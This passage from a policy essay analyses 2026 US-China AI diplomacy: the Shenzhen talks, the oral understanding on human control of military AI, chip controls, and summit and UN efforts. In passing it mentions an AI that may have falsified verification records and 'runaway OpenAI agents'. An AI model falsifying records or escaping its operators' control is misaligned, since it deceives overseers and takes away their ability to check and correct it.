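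$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6} \approx 35\%$$

The call has changed little. If Washington also handed over technical records that a guilty government could fake convincingly only 10% of the time, the figure would fall to about 6%. But such records could reveal how the most advanced American systems work, so even a level 1 arrangement faces the transparency-security trade-off. The Hugging Face case adds another difficulty, because the AI itself may have falsified the records.

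### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention military AI. Yet on 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions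 that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work, and VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. It could cover every strike by an AI-guided drone or only large operations. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack.

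The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one Biden reached in Lima, but less formal. Both governments put the Lima promise on nuclear weapons in writing, whereas the evidence for the Shenzhen promise on military use is an interview with Bessent, an American official. Xi's general remarks about human control are consistent with Bessent's account, so it may well be accurate, but China could still deny having agreed to any particular restriction.

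A clear rule would have some value even without inspectors. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions humans must make.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date, but the announcement was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also told Fox News that both leaders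 wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

It is unclear whether the round of official talks due in November took place. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still carried a note that the next dialogue was due that month, so the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen apparently did not count as the round. By 5 December there was no public sign of a meeting on the 27th, and the governments had not announced any result from the talks, published a definition of an incident, or named the officials who would answer a call.

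### What each government refuses

Trump refuses to accept an international regulator. In Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist regulation" and, according to VOA, called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, had rejected global governance of AI just as firmly at a summit in Delhi in February.

Trump also refuses to slow AI development, telling reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He did not want to open American AI to China either, because he believed the United States led by at least a year and perhaps by two. ChinaTalk's estimate is much lower, at six or seven months. By November he was telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If that is true, the leading country has little to gain from a binding limit, and Trump will probably accept only rules that do not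 reduce the American lead.

Beijing has not offered to slow down either, and Chinese state media treat American proposals for a slowdown as a trap, as the *Global Times* did with Dario Amodei's. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, makes a milder criticism in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), where he suggests that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Bessent seems to hold the position Cui describes. He told CNBC that keeping humans involved in military operations had nothing to do with competition, and that in the race itself "we must stay ahead".

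Trump also suspects a trap. In September he said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading." Both suspicions are reasonable, and both apply to the researchers' 2025 draft treaty. A pause could satisfy both governments only if each could verify the other's compliance and China got something in return for stopping in second place.

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated this in September while calling the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway". This position places few limits on Beijing, because the General Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding and China could veto any binding measure in the Security Council. The ministry also objects to groups that exclude China. When asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Mao Ning, a ministry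 spokeswoman, said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and no place for closed "small circles", according to China News Service.

On one principle, the great powers agree. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen does not mention AI, but Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that it describes "the principle of state consent" as being of paramount importance. The passage was about the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies". Any AI authority that could overrule a great power would violate the same principle. (*The Guardian*, which HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* cites, was at first unsure whether the text was a joint declaration or China's own summary.)

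### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover advanced chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence.

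China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, and a trade truce between the two countries runs out in January (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). According to United Daily News, officials are preparing the AI dialogue within the trade talks, under the same two men, so a breakdown over chips or minerals could also end the safety talks. But the arrangement also gives AI safety the attention of senior officials, which the Geneva talks lacked.

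Chip controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify, because the more ambitious treaty designs depend on counting chips. Bessent sees "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chip industry, and Trump admits that if Americans don't sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves". Inspectors would find it much harder to count chips from Chinese factories whose output foreigners have never seen.

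The controls can be defended even on safety grounds, because they leave China with fewer advanced chips and so limit what a secret project could do in the meantime. The American lead may also make talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. But the lead also makes Trump less willing to accept a limit, and Beijing has little reason to help preserve it.

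### The summits, the UN and other efforts

Other governments have produced a good deal of text, most of it without legal force.

| Result | Legal force | Position of the US and China | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political promise that both governments wrote down | Both made it | 1 |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment that both governments published | Both made it | 1 |
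| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Oral | Only the US has announced it | 1 |
| Declarations of the AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | None | Both signed at Bletchley and Delhi, but not at every summit between | 1 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | A UN resolution created them, but their findings bind nobody | China supports them, and the US voted against the panel's members | 1 |
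| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Voluntary cooperation | China leads it, and the US is outside | 1 |
| Talks on autonomous weapons, from November 2026 | A mandate to write rules that may not be binding | Both went along | 1 so far |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Not yet negotiated | Neither is committed | 1 as proposed |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding law in 27 countries | Neither is a member, but their companies must obey it in Europe | 3, for civilian AI |

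The first AI summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the next summit, in Seoul, China did not sign the ministers' statement, which promised work on thresholds for severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the main statement, while the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later, but it was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the summits had kept both countries involved largely by asking less of them.

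In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence on non-military AI without telling governments what to do. In February 2026 the assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and was overruled, but the panel has no power to require anything of it.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims, sharing technology and setting common standards, appeal to countries with little AI of their own. China has not suggested that the organisation should inspect Chinese data centres or that its members should be able to outvote the Chinese government.

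The decision on autonomous weapons has more potential. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to write a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resists binding rules, so the conference left the text's legal force undecided. The forum works by consensus, so any member can veto the result. Still, the agreement came two days after the Shenzhen meeting, and if Trump and Xi meant what Bessent reported, their diplomats can now try to put it in writing there.

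Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but its declarations are voluntary and need every member's consent. The compact could go beyond level 1 if governments gave the independent checks to an international body, but that would be much harder to ask of Washington and Beijing than a statement about human control.

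The EU's AI Act, the exception in the table, establishes supranational authority over civilian AI. Member governments could adopt it by majority vote, and the European Commission can demand information about the most capable models, evaluate them and fine their developers. This authority exists because EU members had spent decades building the institutions that exercise it, and because they kept military uses and national security out of the law.

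### The most the relationship can bear, or a beginning

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favours talks on limiting Chinese AI, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. VOA reports his argument that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, and that such competition makes cooperation harder. Chan considers "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

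McGuire has been right so far, though November was only a partial test of his view. Within two months of the September summit, American officials had announced the military understanding and the joint guardrails. Despite this apparent progress, neither has a published text or a means of checking, and both are still at level 1.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. After the May summit, China's Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects promising. Abiri suggests that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system.

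The hotline is weaker support for the optimists than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months after agreeing to the hotline, but the treaty followed years of negotiation and needed no inspectors. Washington and Beijing have no draft AI treaty, and neither can tell from outside what a rival is training in its data centres. The contacts that began at Woodside led to nothing larger, and the two governments had to start again after the change of president in Washington.

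A better argument for Sisson's view is that a working channel would require practical work that a later agreement on limits would also need. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, an agreed threshold for notification, and reporting rules for companies in both countries. Officials could put these in place without settling which country is ahead. Triolo also thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, provided that it protects sensitive information.

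McGuire's view is more likely to be right for the next few years, as long as Trump believes the winner takes everything and Xi believes China can still win. Those beliefs could change after a serious accident. Mythos and the runaway OpenAI agents came before a dialogue that neither government had seemed to want a year earlier, though they moved the two countries only from silence to level 1.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could announce more guardrails there, but a published definition of an incident and named officials at each end of the channel would be better evidence that the September agreement is becoming usable.
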